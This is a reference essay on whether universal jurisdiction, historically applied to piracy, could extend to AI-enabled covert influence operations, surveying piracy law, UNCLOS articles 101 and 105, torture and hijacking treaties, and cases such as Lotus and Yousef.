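# Universal Jurisdiction and AI-Enabled Influence Operations

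## Which state may try a crime, and what an influence operation is

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a crime that was committed abroad, by and against foreigners, and that did not affect the state's own interests. Piracy is the oldest example, and only a few other crimes, such as genocide and torture, have been added. Governments and private firms run covert influence operations on social media to sway politics in other countries, and some now use AI to write the posts and run the accounts. The people responsible usually live outside the country they target, often under a government that does not want to prosecute them. The question is whether any state that finds one of them on its territory could try them, as it could try a pirate.

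### Making law, trying and arresting

"Jurisdiction" covers several powers, and a state can have one without the others. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007) separates the power to make rules for people's conduct, the power of courts to decide whether someone broke them, and the power to enforce them by coercion, such as arrest. A parliament may make it a crime for anyone anywhere to forge its country's banknotes, but that country's police may not cross a border to seize the forger unless the other state consents. Conversely, police can arrest a foreigner at another government's request and send him there for trial, even if their own country's law does not cover what he did.

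In criminal cases, the power to make law and the power to try nearly always go together, because criminal courts, unlike civil courts, which often do so in contract disputes, rarely apply another country's law. To try a foreigner for something he did abroad, a court therefore needs a law of its own state that can properly apply to him there, and most arguments about universal jurisdiction are about how far such laws may reach. The power to arrest is much narrower. Any state's navy may board a pirate ship on the high seas and seize the crew, but as Oxman notes, the right to try someone for genocide, torture or war crimes generally does not include a right to enter another country or board a foreign ship.

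### The grounds for a trial

In 2008 African governments complained that European courts were abusing universal jurisdiction. The African Union and the European Union then appointed six independent experts to define the term. Their report, the Council of the European Union's *AU-EU Expert Report on the Principle of Universal Jurisdiction* (2009), describes five grounds on which a state may try someone under customary international law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding.

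| Ground | When a state may try someone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The crime happened on its soil, or took effect there | A man fires across a border and kills someone on the other side; both states may try him |
| Nationality | The suspect is its citizen | France tries a French citizen for a murder in Brazil |
| Passive personality | The victim is its citizen, at least where the crime is serious violence | Germany tries a foreigner for killing a German tourist abroad |
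| Protective principle | The act abroad threatens its security or basic government functions | The United States tries a foreigner who printed false dollars overseas |
| Universality | None of the above applies, but the crime is one that any state may try | Switzerland tries a Gambian for crimes against humanity in The Gambia |

Territory, nationality, passive personality and the protective principle each rest on a link between the state and the crime, which lawyers call a nexus. Several states can have a link to the same act, and the experts found no rule that ranks their claims. Some diplomats would like such a rule, and in the discussion paper *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction* (2016), the chair of a UN working group proposed that states without a link should step in only when the suspect's own state and the state where the crime happened are unable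 or unwilling to prosecute. The paper did not reflect a consensus among governments.

Territory is the ground for jurisdiction that causes the most trouble with online publishing, because it can rest on where an act has effects. In the leading case, the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and Turkish sailors drowned. Turkey put the French officer of the watch on trial. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled that Turkey was free to do so because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Speech is harder to tie to one territory because, as Oxman points out, a statement made in one country can have effects in many, and material on the internet potentially affects every state.

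Courts differ on when effects within a country give it jurisdiction over online conduct abroad. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and the service mainly addressed users there. American courts generally look for activity aimed at the place where the court sits. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of the law, asks for "a substantial effect" within the territory, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open online casebook. On the broadest reading, nearly every country could prosecute nearly any public post, and effects jurisdiction would start to resemble universal jurisdiction but would not be limited to a short list of crimes. The narrower reading seems safer to rely on here, and it still gives a country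 a claim to jurisdiction when a campaign deliberately targets its voters.

The other two contested grounds fit such campaigns less easily. Oxman worries that passive personality could let a tourist's country try a drunk driver who hit the tourist's taxi in the driver's own home town, under laws the driver had no reason to know. German law partly addresses this by requiring that the act also be a crime where it happened. A campaign aimed at a whole electorate also rarely has the kind of individual victim these laws cover. The protective principle seems a closer fit, since an attack on an election is an attack on how a state governs itself. The American Law Institute's examples, in H2O's *Protective Principle*, include espionage, counterfeiting and the murder of officials but not attacks on elections, though the wording leaves room for other examples.

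Unlike the other bases of jurisdiction, universal jurisdiction depends on the type of crime. A state with a territorial link may punish shoplifting as well as murder, but Boe (2024) observes in *Rethinking Universal Criminal Jurisdiction* that universal jurisdiction covers only particular crimes. The AU-EU experts wrote that states by and large accept it for piracy, genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. Extending it to influence campaigns therefore requires showing that this type of conduct belongs on the list, and showing how bad one campaign was is not enough.

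Under the experts' definition, a case counts as universal jurisdiction if no link existed when the crime took place, so a suspect's later arrival in the country does not create one. Many states nonetheless refuse to start a trial until the suspect is in the country, and some require the suspect or the victims to live there, while others allow proceedings against an absent defendant. Requirements of presence or residence limit when a state uses its jurisdiction but are not the source of it. Oxman records doubt about whether a state may try a traveller in transit merely because he is physically there, for acts its courts could not otherwise reach.

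### What universal jurisdiction is not

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, has had the scope and application of universal jurisdiction on its agenda since 2009, when Tanzania raised it on behalf of the African states. For the 2026 session, the Assembly invited a working group to consider how the principle "is distinct from other related concepts". The core definition is largely undisputed. In *The scope and Application of the principle of Universal Jurisdiction*, the Indian legal adviser Mythili (2025) described a state that claims authority over an offender regardless of his nationality or where the crime took place, and without any link between the state and the offender. The difficulty is in distinguishing the principle from related concepts that often arise in the same cases.

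Universal jurisdiction is most often confused with the duty to extradite or prosecute. Under many treaties, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or pass the case to its own prosecutors. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, reported in 2014 that every specialised treaty against international terrorism since 1970 contains this duty, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. Universal jurisdiction gives a state the power to try a crime, while this duty obliges it to act on a case. A state must have jurisdiction before it can prosecute. For example, one article of the UN Convention against Torture requires each member state to give its courts authority over torture suspects who are present and whom it does not extradite, and another requires it to extradite them or send the case to prosecutors. The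 duty also applies when the court's authority rests on territory or nationality, and it binds only states that have joined the treaty. Oxman writes that such treaties "come close to establishing a system of universal jurisdiction", which is probably why people use the two terms interchangeably.

Trial by an international court is also distinct from universal jurisdiction, which concerns what a national court may do. The International Criminal Court in The Hague has only the authority that its founding treaty gives it. It can act only where a crime took place on a member state's territory or the suspect is a member state's national, unless a state accepts its authority for a particular situation or the UN Security Council refers a situation to it. Territory and nationality are ordinary links, which the court has through its member states. The Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction*,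 an overview from the research and education agency of the US federal courts, describes international tribunals as exercising universal jurisdiction through treaties, though they do not under the AU-EU experts' definition.

The same overview makes a different kind of mistake when it lists The Gambia's 2019 case against Myanmar as an example of universal jurisdiction. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice for breaking the Genocide Convention in its treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. That court decides whether a state broke its obligations and what the state owes as a result. It cannot try individuals or send anyone to prison. The case does resemble universal jurisdiction in that The Gambia had suffered no injury of its own. In 2022 the court let the case proceed because every member of the Convention has an interest in seeing the others keep it. But a state's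 responsibility for a wrong and a person's guilt for a crime are separate findings, and one episode can lead to both. If an official pays for a covert campaign abroad, the target country may have a complaint against the official's government, whether or not any court could try the official.

The term is used loosely in the statistics too. The *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), compiled by the Swiss anti-impunity group TRIAL International and several partners, covers 86 cases in 20 countries. It includes prosecutions based on the nationality of the suspect or the victim, so 86 overstates the number of cases in which the prosecuting state had no link. All 86 concern international crimes such as torture and war crimes, so they offer no precedent for trying someone over a propaganda campaign.

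### Influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shape opinion or politics in another country while hiding who is behind it. Typically, a team in one country runs accounts that pose as townspeople in another. The accounts praise one candidate, criticize a rival and repost each other until the view looks common. A campaign that shared only accurate news stories, picked to make one party look bad, could still be an influence operation, because the deception is about who is speaking.

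Unlike open propaganda, an influence operation hides its source. A state broadcaster that airs slanted news under its own name may be crude or dishonest, but viewers know who is speaking and can discount it. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a website with a real owner and real journalists that conceals that a foreign ministry funds it. Under the definition used here, that counts as an influence operation if the ministry also gives the website a campaign to run.

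An influence operation also differs from hacking. A hacker breaks into or damages a computer system, while the people who run an influence operation can open accounts as any other user does, usually in breach of the platform's rules. Two Russian efforts around the 2016 US election show the difference and how one effort can involve both. American prosecutors charged staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, over accounts that posed as Americans. They separately charged Russian military intelligence officers with stealing emails from the Democratic Party. According to that second indictment, the officers then released the emails through invented online personas, so they followed the hacking with an influence operation.

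AI changes the methods of influence operations more than their nature. An operation is AI-enabled if the people behind it use generative models, which produce text, images or sound on request, or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They may use these tools to write and translate posts, make pictures, run accounts or plan the campaign. A few people who do not speak the target country's language can now publish in it fluently, give each account its own style and have it answer replies, which used to take a large paid staff. Whether such campaigns also change more minds is a separate question. The model may run on a company's servers in a country with no other part in the campaign, which adds another state to the question of who may try whom.

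### An invented case

Suppose a firm in State A sells covert campaigns. An official of State B hires it to influence an election in State D. The firm's employees use an AI model hosted in State C to write posts in the language of D's voters and to run accounts that pose as local people. After the vote, police stop one of those employees at an airport in State E.

State E has no link to the crime. Nobody planned or carried out any part of the campaign there, and the employee, the official and the voters are not its citizens. The campaign did not affect E's elections, its security or the workings of its government.

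## How piracy became a crime any state may try

State E could try the employee only under universal jurisdiction, and piracy is the one crime for which governments have accepted that power for centuries. Anyone who wants to extend it to another crime has to know why governments accepted it for piracy. Legal historians disagree about the reason, and their explanations imply different limits on the power.

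### From Cicero to the law of the sea

The Roman statesman Cicero called the pirate "the common enemy of all" in *On Duties* (44 BC). He was writing about oaths, not trials. He thought a man who promises pirates a ransom and then keeps his money does no wrong, because a pirate is not the kind of enemy who is owed good faith. According to Chadwick's *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction*, Cicero's target was the seafaring peoples of Cilicia, on the south coast of modern Turkey. Around 1600, the jurists Alberico Gentili and Hugo Grotius used the idea to distinguish states from bands of robbers.

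The English judge Edward Coke used the wording that later courts quoted, *hostis humani generis* (enemy of the human race), in a treatise he wrote in 1628. English admiralty courts then attached legal consequences to the phrase. In 1696, in *Rex v. Dawson*, a London court tried members of Henry Every's pirate crew, which had robbed a ship of the Mughal emperor. The judge told the jurors that piracy was "only a sea term for robbery" and that the English king shared with other rulers the power to punish it in the most distant seas. The jury acquitted the men of robbing the emperor's ship. A second jury convicted them of stealing the English ship they had sailed in, so the conviction rested on ordinary ties to England.

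The US Supreme Court adopted the same definition in 1820. Thomas Smith and his shipmates had mutinied in a Caribbean port, seized an armed ship and robbed a Spanish vessel. The statute punished piracy "as defined by the law of nations", and the defence objected that this did not define the crime. In *United States v. Smith*, Justice Joseph Story answered that the law of nations defined piracy as robbery on the high seas, and he cited English and continental authorities who agreed in a long footnote. In *United States v. Furlong*, decided the same term, the court held that every nation could punish robbery at sea. It did not extend this rule to murder when the killer, the victim and the ship were all foreign, although murder was the graver crime.

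Judge John Bassett Moore gave the rule its classic modern statement in 1927, in his dissent in the *Lotus* case. The case concerned a collision between ships, so his remarks on piracy were not part of the ruling. Moore wrote that no nation has the duty to police the high seas, and that a pirate therefore loses the protection of his flag and becomes someone "whom any nation may in the interest of all capture and punish". A parliament cannot create universal jurisdiction by calling a crime piracy, and Moore pointed out that many countries' laws use the word for acts that are not piracy under international law.

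In 1932 a group of American scholars organised by Harvard Law School published a draft treaty on piracy. In their view international law gave each state an unusual power to punish pirates under its own law, but did not itself punish them. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British colonies, considered attempted robbery in *In re Piracy Jure Gentium* (1934). Armed men in two Chinese junks had chased and fired on a Chinese cargo junk, and the Royal Navy brought them to Hong Kong before they had stolen anything. The Hong Kong court acquitted them because no robbery had taken place. The Privy Council advised that a failed attempt at robbery is also piracy. Britain had no link of nationality or territory to the attack, though its merchants had an interest in safe waters off Hong Kong.

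The International Law Commission, drawing on the Harvard text, wrote draft articles in 1956 that became the piracy provisions of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated them. The Institute of International Law (2023), a private association of leading jurists, resolved that the 1982 provisions reflect customary law, so they also bind countries that never joined the convention, such as the United States. The Commission is now writing a further set of articles and has taken its definition of piracy from the 1982 text. Fife (2026), who chairs its drafting committee, reported on the new articles in July in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*.

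### The definition in article 101

Article 101 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines piracy. The United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* reproduces the article.

The act must be illegal violence, detention or "depredation", an old word for plunder. This is wider than Story's definition of piracy as robbery, because it covers gunmen who hold a crew hostage but take nothing. Whether it covers attempts is less clear. Roach (2010), in *Countering Piracy off Somalia*, notes that the article mentions neither attempts nor conspiracy, and that Britain proposed including attempts in 1958 without success. Other provisions cover much of what the article leaves out. Under article 103, a vessel is a pirate ship if the people in control of it intend to use it for piracy, so a navy need not wait for a robbery before acting.

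The attackers must act "for private ends", which lawyers usually read as excluding acts done for a state. They must also be the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft. A warship's crew cannot commit piracy unless they have mutinied and taken control of the ship.

Piracy on the high seas requires one ship to attack another. In 1985 Palestinian gunmen who had boarded the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* as passengers seized it and killed an American. On the usual reading of the law, this was not piracy because no second ship took part. The Institute of International Law (2009) acknowledged that the two-ship requirement leaves out some violence that endangers shipping.

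An attack counts as piracy only if it happens on the high seas or in another place outside every state's jurisdiction, such as an unclaimed island. Roach explains that for this purpose the high seas include the exclusive economic zone, the belt up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals but not general policing. The same attack in the territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles, is instead "armed robbery against ships", and foreign navies have no general right to intervene there.

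Somali gangs exploited that boundary by retreating into territorial waters that their collapsed government could not patrol. In June 2008 the UN Security Council let foreign navies pursue them there, but only with the consent of Somalia's transitional government. Indonesia, which had pirates of its own and worried about its sovereignty, insisted on a clause under which the resolution would not create customary international law.

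The last two parts of the article cover people who willingly help operate a ship knowing it is a pirate ship, and people who incite or intentionally facilitate piracy. A definition written with attackers in mind can therefore also cover the people who supply them.

### Article 105 and the place of trial

Under article 105, every state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and arrest the people on board, though only warships and other authorised government vessels may carry out the seizure. The courts of the state "which carried out the seizure" may then decide on the penalties. The article does not mention other courts, and lawyers disagree about whether other states may also try the pirates.

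On the narrow reading, only the capturing state may try the suspect. *Pirates Trials in States without a Crime of Piracy* describes challenges to trials in countries near Somalia on the ground that only the captor's authority was beyond dispute. *UNCLOS, but No Cigar* goes further and argues that the article would keep piracy cases out of international courts such as the International Criminal Court. The drafting history gives the narrow reading some support, since the Harvard draft of 1932 would have allowed a trial in any state with lawful custody of the suspect and the treaties contain no such provision.

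On the wider reading, the word "may" permits the captor to hold a trial without forbidding other states to do so. The customary rule that any state could try a pirate is older than the convention, and article 100 requires states to cooperate against piracy. Most recent practice fits this reading. In 2006 an American warship, the USS *Churchill*, captured ten Somalis who had attacked an Indian vessel, and the United States sent them to Kenya, which had no link to the attack and had not made the arrest. Kenya's High Court upheld their convictions, relying partly on the convention, although parliament had not yet made it part of national law. Other states went on sending suspects to Kenya, and the Security Council encouraged them.

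The wider reading seems better, but if State E's police had found a pirate at the airport, article 105 would not clearly authorise a trial, because E had seized no ship. E would have to rely on customary law.

### Why piracy and not other crimes

One common explanation is that any nation could punish piracy because it was so evil. Since the Second World War, courts and scholars have used this explanation to argue that universal jurisdiction should cover other terrible crimes. *The Piracy Analogy* (Kontorovich, 2003) argues, mainly on the evidence of privateering, that the explanation gets the history wrong.

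A privateer was a private captain whose government licensed him, by a letter of marque, to seize its enemies' merchant ships. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century every maritime power issued these licences. Officials rarely asked about an applicant's character and did not supervise him at sea. He fired on ships that resisted, as a pirate would, and then took his capture to a special court, which checked that his licence covered it and ordered its sale. The government usually kept about a tenth. If the enemy caught him, he could expect to go home at the end of the war, but any nation that caught a pirate could hang him.

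The pirate and the privateer committed the same acts, so Kontorovich concludes that the acts cannot explain why the law treated them differently. Defendants in piracy trials often did not deny the robberies and argued only about the licence. Captain William Kidd claimed at his trial in London in 1701 that the ships he took carried French passes, which would have made them lawful prizes under his commission. Nobody could defend genocide that way, since a government's permission does not make it less wrong. The law also treated some worse crimes less strictly, as the court did with murder in *Furlong*.

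Kontorovich considers the objection that a licence can change the morality of an act, as a declaration of war does for killing, so people at the time might have seen unlicensed robbery as different from privateering and much worse. He answers that many of them saw little difference. In the 1790s a Virginia judge asked whether privateering was "any thing but piracy licensed imperialy", and most maritime powers gave it up only in 1856. This is strong evidence that robbery at sea did not shock people as genocide does now. It is weaker evidence against the idea that unlicensed robbery was especially dangerous, since a government could call off its privateers but not pirates.

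Chadwick develops that second idea. He agrees that robbery at sea is not comparable to genocide, but he thinks attitudes hardened in the early eighteenth century, when European states came to see pirates as a threat to trade and to the state itself. The court that tried Kidd heard pirates denounced as enemies of all mankind. In 1705 a Scottish court trying the English captain Thomas Green declared that all mankind had an interest in pursuing pirates anywhere. On his account, universal jurisdiction protects whatever the community of states values most in a given period, and piracy counted as a heinous crime because it endangered what governments valued most at the time.

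Privateering fits this version better than it fits the claim about evil acts, because a licensed raider served a state. The trials of Kidd and Green are weak evidence for a universal rule, though, because neither court needed one. Kidd was a British subject with an English commission, and the ship that Green supposedly robbed was Scottish. Green was also probably innocent. Prosecutors had good reason to use grand language about mankind, but that language does not show that governments would have spent money pursuing pirates who had robbed only foreigners.

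Kontorovich points out that some state could nearly always try pirates without a special rule, even though the high seas are no state's territory. The flag of the attacked ship gave one state jurisdiction, as in the *Lotus* case, and the pirates and their victims had nationalities. The lack of a territorial court therefore does not quite explain why any state may try piracy. The difficulty was catching pirates. The high seas were vast and no police force patrolled them, so a rule that let any passing warship act was useful. Other governments also had little reason to object. Shearer (2008), in *Piracy*, writes that pirates acknowledged no allegiance to any flag, whether or not they flew one, so no government could easily complain that a foreign navy had interfered with its ship.

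The remaining explanation is self-interest. In *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction*, Kontorovich (2004) notes that a state that tries a pirate with whom it has no link pays for the whole trial, while other countries get most of the benefit. Governments should not want to hold such trials, and he finds that they hardly ever did. He suggests that the rule mainly spared states from having to prove a link to the pirates they caught. Pirates carried several flags, forged papers and repainted their ships, and the victims might be on the other side of the world by the time of the trial. A state could be fairly sure that a captured crew had attacked its ships, or were its citizens, but be unable to prove it in court.

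In *United States v. Holmes* (1820), the ship used in the robbery had been built in Baltimore and one of its two captains was American, but it had sailed from Buenos Aires without papers and nobody could prove its nationality. The Supreme Court put the burden of proving it on the prisoners. *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (Kontorovich 2019) describes a case in which Britain had the power to try pirates but preferred not to use it. In the 1830s a Royal Navy captain named Trotter crossed to the African coast to catch pirates who had robbed an American brig, and Britain sent them to the United States for trial. Justice Story, who presided, told the jury that Trotter had nothing to gain, and noted that this was the first time the British had seized pirates for an attack on Americans.

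The surviving record is limited. The historian Alfred Rubin found fewer than five trials in three hundred years that relied on universal jurisdiction. Kontorovich concedes that old courts reported few cases and that captains sometimes hanged pirates at sea without trial. Modern piracy is much better documented.

### How often states have used the power

Kontorovich and Art (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy*, counted how many pirate attacks led to a trial in a state with no link to the attack. They chose piracy because shipping organisations record attacks, while nobody knows how many acts of torture go unreported. They checked reports from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, against those of an industry body, US naval intelligence and the press. They excluded attacks in ports and territorial waters but kept failed attacks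 on the high seas, which left 1,158 incidents between 1998 and 2009. For each incident, they looked for criminal charges in a state with no link to it, and they counted one case per attack regardless of the number of defendants.

| Period | Attacks on the high seas | Prosecuted by a state with no link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 754 | 4 | 0.53% |
| 2008–2009 | 404 | 13 | 3.22% |
| Whole period | 1,158 | 17 | 1.47% |

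Kenya brought thirteen of the seventeen cases, China two, and India and Yemen one each. The Indian case began in 1999, when pirates from Indonesia seized the *Alondra Rainbow*, a Japanese-owned ship registered in Panama. The Indian navy caught them after a long search. A Mumbai court sentenced fifteen men to seven years in prison, but a higher court acquitted them all in 2005, after the Japanese captain had refused to identify them.

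These figures do not measure a pirate's whole risk of punishment, because they leave out trials by states with a link to the attack. Such trials were probably few. The reports mention an investigation by local authorities in fewer than 150 of the 1,158 attacks, and many crews never report an attack, so the true share was probably lower still. American police make an arrest and refer someone for prosecution in about 27 percent of reported robberies. Arrest and referral is a looser measure than prosecution, but that difference does not explain a gap this large.

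Navies often release pirates they have caught. In December 2009 the Dutch navy held a group whose victims had photographed them. The photographs should have made the case easy, but the navy released the group because the European Union could not find a country willing to prosecute. The chief prosecutor in Hamburg said that German courts "cannot, and should not, act as World Police" and would act only where Germany had a definite interest.

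Piracy off Somalia led to more prosecutions after 2008. About twenty countries sent warships, and the United States and European governments arranged for Kenya to try the suspects they caught. In eight of Kenya's twelve cases from 2008 and 2009, the attacked ship flew the flag of the capturing state or of one of its close partners. States mostly arranged trials for attacks that had affected their own interests, and they passed the cost of those trials to Kenya. By early 2010 Kenya was complaining that its partners had not given the help they had promised. It announced that it would take no more suspects, though it later softened this position.

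Scharf, Newton and Sterio report in *Prosecuting Maritime Piracy* that twenty countries brought more than 1,000 Somali pirates to justice between 2008 and 2012. In 2011 the Security Council first described piracy as subject to universal jurisdiction. Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of "Universal Jurisdiction" in Response to Somali Piracy*, disputes that these developments revived the old rule. He collected the prosecutions of 1,248 suspects in 23 states over ten years from 2006. The thirteen states that sent warships tried 22 percent of the suspects, in cases where the pirates had harmed those states' ships, nationals or companies. Ten states in the region tried the other 78 percent. Somalia, the suspects' own country, tried 43 percent of the regional total, or about a third of all the suspects. The other regional states either had a close connection to the attack or acted for a navy's government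 under an agreement that brought them money and other help.

Garrod concludes that universal jurisdiction in the usual sense does not exist in customary law, even for piracy. He argues that states may try pirates because they have a close link to the case, and that piracy is special only in that they need not prove the link. He calls this "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction". His argument is close to Kontorovich's account of *Holmes*, but Kontorovich regards the rule that any state may try pirates as undeniable, because courts, treaties and statutes in many countries affirm it. Kontorovich argues only that states use the rule when it suits them.

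Kontorovich is more persuasive on this point. Germany's wish for a trial and Europe's help in paying for it did not give Kenya a link to an attack on a German ship. Under the AU-EU experts' definition, which depends on the trying state's own links at the time of the crime, Kenya was using universal jurisdiction. Garrod's figures are still a serious warning for anyone who hopes to extend the rule. Even for piracy, hardly any state has tried foreigners unless it had an interest of its own or a partner that wanted the trial.

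### The five features of piracy

The features below are this reference's summary, and no court or treaty uses them as a test. They overlap with the six listed in Kontorovich's 2004 article. His list also includes uniform punishment, because a conviction in one country would bar a second trial elsewhere, and without uniformity a suspect's punishment would depend heavily on who caught them. That feature was plausible when every nation hanged pirates, but punishments now vary. A Chinese court sentenced a pirate to death in 2000, and an Indian court gave seven years for a similar hijacking.

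The first three features come from the wording of article 101, so a case that lacks any of them is not piracy. The fourth, harm to many states, is a reason for the rule, and a prosecutor need not prove it in each case. The fifth concerns the trial.

1. A narrow, agreed definition. Story could cite writers from many countries for the same short phrase, and governments have kept the treaty wording since 1958.
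2. Private actors. Pirates did not work for a government, so putting them on trial did not put a government on trial.
3. A place outside any state. The arrest did not require one country's police to enter another.
4. Harm to many states. Pirates attacked ships of many flags, so most trading nations could expect to be victims at some point.
5. A captor free to hold the trial. A state that seizes a pirate ship may try the crew in its own courts without asking their governments, although it may also let them go.

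## Why few other crimes followed piracy

Britain tried in the nineteenth century to have the slave trade treated like piracy, but for decades it failed. In 1817 Sir William Scott, an English admiralty judge, ordered the release of the *Louis*, a French slave ship that a British patrol had seized off West Africa. He held that slave trading was not piracy under international law, and that in peacetime no navy had the right to stop another country's ships. The United States in 1820 and Britain in 1824 then made slave trading piracy under their own statutes, but these laws gave their courts no power over foreigners on foreign ships. Kontorovich notes that Britain pressed for universal jurisdiction over the slave trade in the middle of the century, and that the crime gained that status only much later, at an uncertain date.

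Slave traders, like pirates, were private people working on the high seas, and their business was far crueller than robbery. But unlike pirates, they had governments to object for them. French, Spanish and Portuguese merchants profited from the trade, and their governments did not want British captains searching their ships.

Since the Second World War, governments have accepted universal jurisdiction over a few more crimes. Some were added by treaty and others by custom, as courts and parliaments claimed the power and other governments accepted it.

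| Crime | Route | What a state may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions | Treaties of 1949 | Must search for suspects and try them or hand them over |
| Other serious war crimes, including those in civil wars | Custom | May try suspects |
| Torture by or for officials | Treaty of 1984 | Must extradite or prosecute a suspect on its territory |
| Genocide | Custom and national laws | May try suspects |
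| Crimes against humanity | Custom and national laws | May try suspects |

### War crimes and torture

Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. The conventions list certain violations as grave breaches, including wilful killing, torture and hostage-taking. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), a representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2025 that each state must search for suspects whatever their nationality, even if the case has no link to that state.

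On paper this rule goes further than the law of piracy, which lets a navy release the pirates it catches. But states hardly used the rule for more than forty years. One of the earliest convictions came in 1994, when a Danish court sentenced Refik Sarić, a Bosnian asylum seeker, for abusing fellow prisoners in a camp in Bosnia.

Grave breaches occur only in wars between states, including occupations. For civil wars, the Red Cross relies on customary law. It holds that enough states have claimed universal jurisdiction over other serious war crimes, believing the law allowed it, to give every state that right. Equatorial Guinea has said that universal jurisdiction rests mainly on specific treaties and not on custom. On that view, universal jurisdiction would not cover many war crimes committed in civil wars.

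The Convention against Torture added a crime that is nearly the reverse of piracy, which must be committed for private ends. The convention defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as getting a confession or punishing the victim. A public official must inflict it, instigate it or at least acquiesce in it, so a gang that tortures a rival for money is outside the treaty unless officials are involved.

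Universal jurisdiction is not limited to private actors. Governments agreed in a treaty on torture to let foreign courts try people who acted for a state, but each government could decline to join. Even so, Kontorovich counts the extension of universal jurisdiction to people acting with state authority among the most controversial developments in modern international law.

### Genocide and crimes against humanity

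The 1948 Genocide Convention does not provide for universal jurisdiction. The UN's first draft would have let any state try a suspect, but delegates removed that provision. The final treaty provides for trial in the courts of the country where the genocide happened or in an international court, which did not yet exist. Since governments usually organise genocide, this left most trials to the state least likely to hold them.

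The power came through custom instead. In 1960 Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. He had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps in Europe before Israel existed, so territory and nationality gave Israel no clear claim. The Israeli courts relied on universal jurisdiction, with piracy as a precedent, and on the connection between Israel and the Jewish people. Kontorovich therefore doubts that this was a pure case of universal jurisdiction. He agrees with the political scientist Gary Bass that Israel felt directly injured in a way that the usual grounds did not cover. Later courts still cited the judgment as authority, and many parliaments claimed the power when they brought national law into line with the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

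Crimes against humanity are murder, enslavement, persecution and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The torture treaty obliges states to prosecute torture at home, but no general treaty does the same for crimes against humanity. In 2019 the International Law Commission finished a draft that includes a duty to extradite or prosecute suspects. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) describes how the draft stalled for five years before the General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to open formal negotiations, which the legal committee discussed in October 2026. A treaty is still years away, even though most governments accept the definition of the crime in the International Criminal Court's treaty and courts have tried people for it since the Nuremberg trials of 1945 and 1946.

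### How the hijacking and torture treaties work

In September 1970 Palestinian gunmen forced several airliners to land, most of them at a desert airstrip in Jordan, and blew them up after taking the passengers off. That December governments adopted the Hague hijacking convention, which became the model for later treaties, including the Convention against Torture.

The convention defines a hijacker narrowly, as a person on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes or takes control of it by force or threats, or tries to. The definition does not mention motive, so governments did not have to agree on whether a hijacker was a terrorist, a refugee or a freedom fighter. The convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft.

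Next it assigns jurisdiction. States with a link to the crime, such as the one where the aircraft is registered or the one where it lands with the hijacker still on board, must give their courts power to try it. Every other party must do the same for any hijacker on its territory whom it does not extradite. Finally, a state that holds a suspect and does not extradite him must pass the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The prosecutors decide on charges as they would for any serious crime, so the duty does not guarantee a trial.

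If a man hijacks a Japanese airliner and later surfaces in Peru, the hijacking treaty requires Peru to either extradite him or give the file to its own prosecutors. Peru can act even if it has no link to the hijacking, because Japan agreed in advance that any party could do so. Such treaties rest on consent, unlike universal jurisdiction, and lawyers disagree about whether a party may use one to try a citizen of a country that never joined. The disagreement hardly matters for hijacking, since nearly every state has joined, but it would matter a great deal for a crime that some governments sponsor, because those governments would have the most reason to stay out.

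The torture convention follows the same steps, as do the treaties on aircraft sabotage (1971), attacks on diplomats (1973) and hostage-taking (1979). Britain told the legal committee in 2025 that international agreements are generally the best way to decide whether a crime should come under universal jurisdiction, and judging by the record since 1970, governments have preferred to decide it that way.

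### Terrorism without a definition

In one American case, prosecutors relied on universal jurisdiction for a crime that governments have not defined. Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, later planned to blow up a dozen American airliners over the Pacific. In December 1994 he tested a bomb by leaving it on a Philippine Airlines flight to Tokyo when he got off at a stopover, and it killed a Japanese passenger. Prosecutors in New York charged him with that bombing as well as the larger plot, although neither the aircraft nor the victim was American.

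In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), the federal appeals court in New York rejected the trial judge's reasoning that universal jurisdiction covered the test bombing. It held that customary law did not allow universal jurisdiction over terrorism, partly because states had not reached "anything like consensus on the definition of terrorism". It also refused to treat scholars' opinions as a source of law, or to extend universal jurisdiction to a new crime by analogy with those already covered.

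The court upheld the conviction anyway, because the 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage covers placing a bomb on an airliner and Congress had passed a statute to implement it. The court also applied the protective principle, since the test was a rehearsal for attacks meant to change American foreign policy. Governments had not agreed on a definition of terrorism, but they had long agreed on how to define the crime of putting a bomb on a plane. Anyone drafting a crime of foreign influence faces the same choice between defining it by a broad label and defining it by a specific act.

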